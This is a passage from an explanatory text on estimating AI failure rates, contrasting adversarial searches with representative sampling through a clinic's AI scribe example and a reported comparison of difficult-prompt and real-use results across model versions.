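A certificate of this kind is the same statistical limit as before, with a precise description of the inputs it covers, rather than a proof about every input. Certifying a failure rate below one in a million therefore still takes about three million clean tests. The interval accounts for chance in the sampling but not for errors by the checker or differences between the generated prompts and real ones. A clinic could use Lumos to describe consultations by complaint, medicines and whether anyone mentions allergies. The certificate would apply to the generated dialogues, however, and in Fox and colleagues' audit the written consultations produced fewer failures than the recordings of British doctors with actors.

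### Why failures from a search don't give a rate

The violation rate combines how often each input occurs with how often the system fails on it:

violation rate = Σ D(x) × P( y ∈ B(x) ), summed over all inputs x

An adversarial search looks for situations in which the system fails often, regardless of how often those situations occur in use. Suppose the clinic's search produces 1,000 notes, and 200 contain an invented allergy. All 200 come from consultations in which the telephone rings just after the doctor asks about allergies, and the scribe fails on 20% of those. If the telephone rings at that moment in one consultation in 50, these failures add 0.4 percentage points to the violation rate. If it does so in one in 10,000, they add 0.002 percentage points. The search finds 200 failures in both cases, and a longer search would have changed that number even though the scribe was the same.

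A search can also make a system look safer than it is. Jones and colleagues point out that optimisation can find failures too rare to occur in practice while missing others because it searches the wrong inputs. So 3,000 clean notes from a search don't justify the 0.1% limit, even though the inputs were meant to be harder than usual.

Counting faults has the same problem. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM programs in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure, on average, once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

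Williams and colleagues compared the two kinds of test, using OpenAI's set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and a representative sample of conversations. In 13 cases, the real rate of some forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Results on the difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven of these cases, and results on the representative sample did so in 12. For example, the failure rate on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

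A clinic can still test risky consultations more heavily if it knows how common they are. Suppose it tests 1,500 telephone consultations and 1,500 others, each group chosen at random, and finds 30 bad notes in the first group and none in the second. The raw rate is 1%. But if 10% of the clinic's consultations are by telephone, the estimate for ordinary use is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0%, or 0.2%. The clinic can't weight recordings generated by an adversarial search this way, because it doesn't know how often they would occur in ordinary use.
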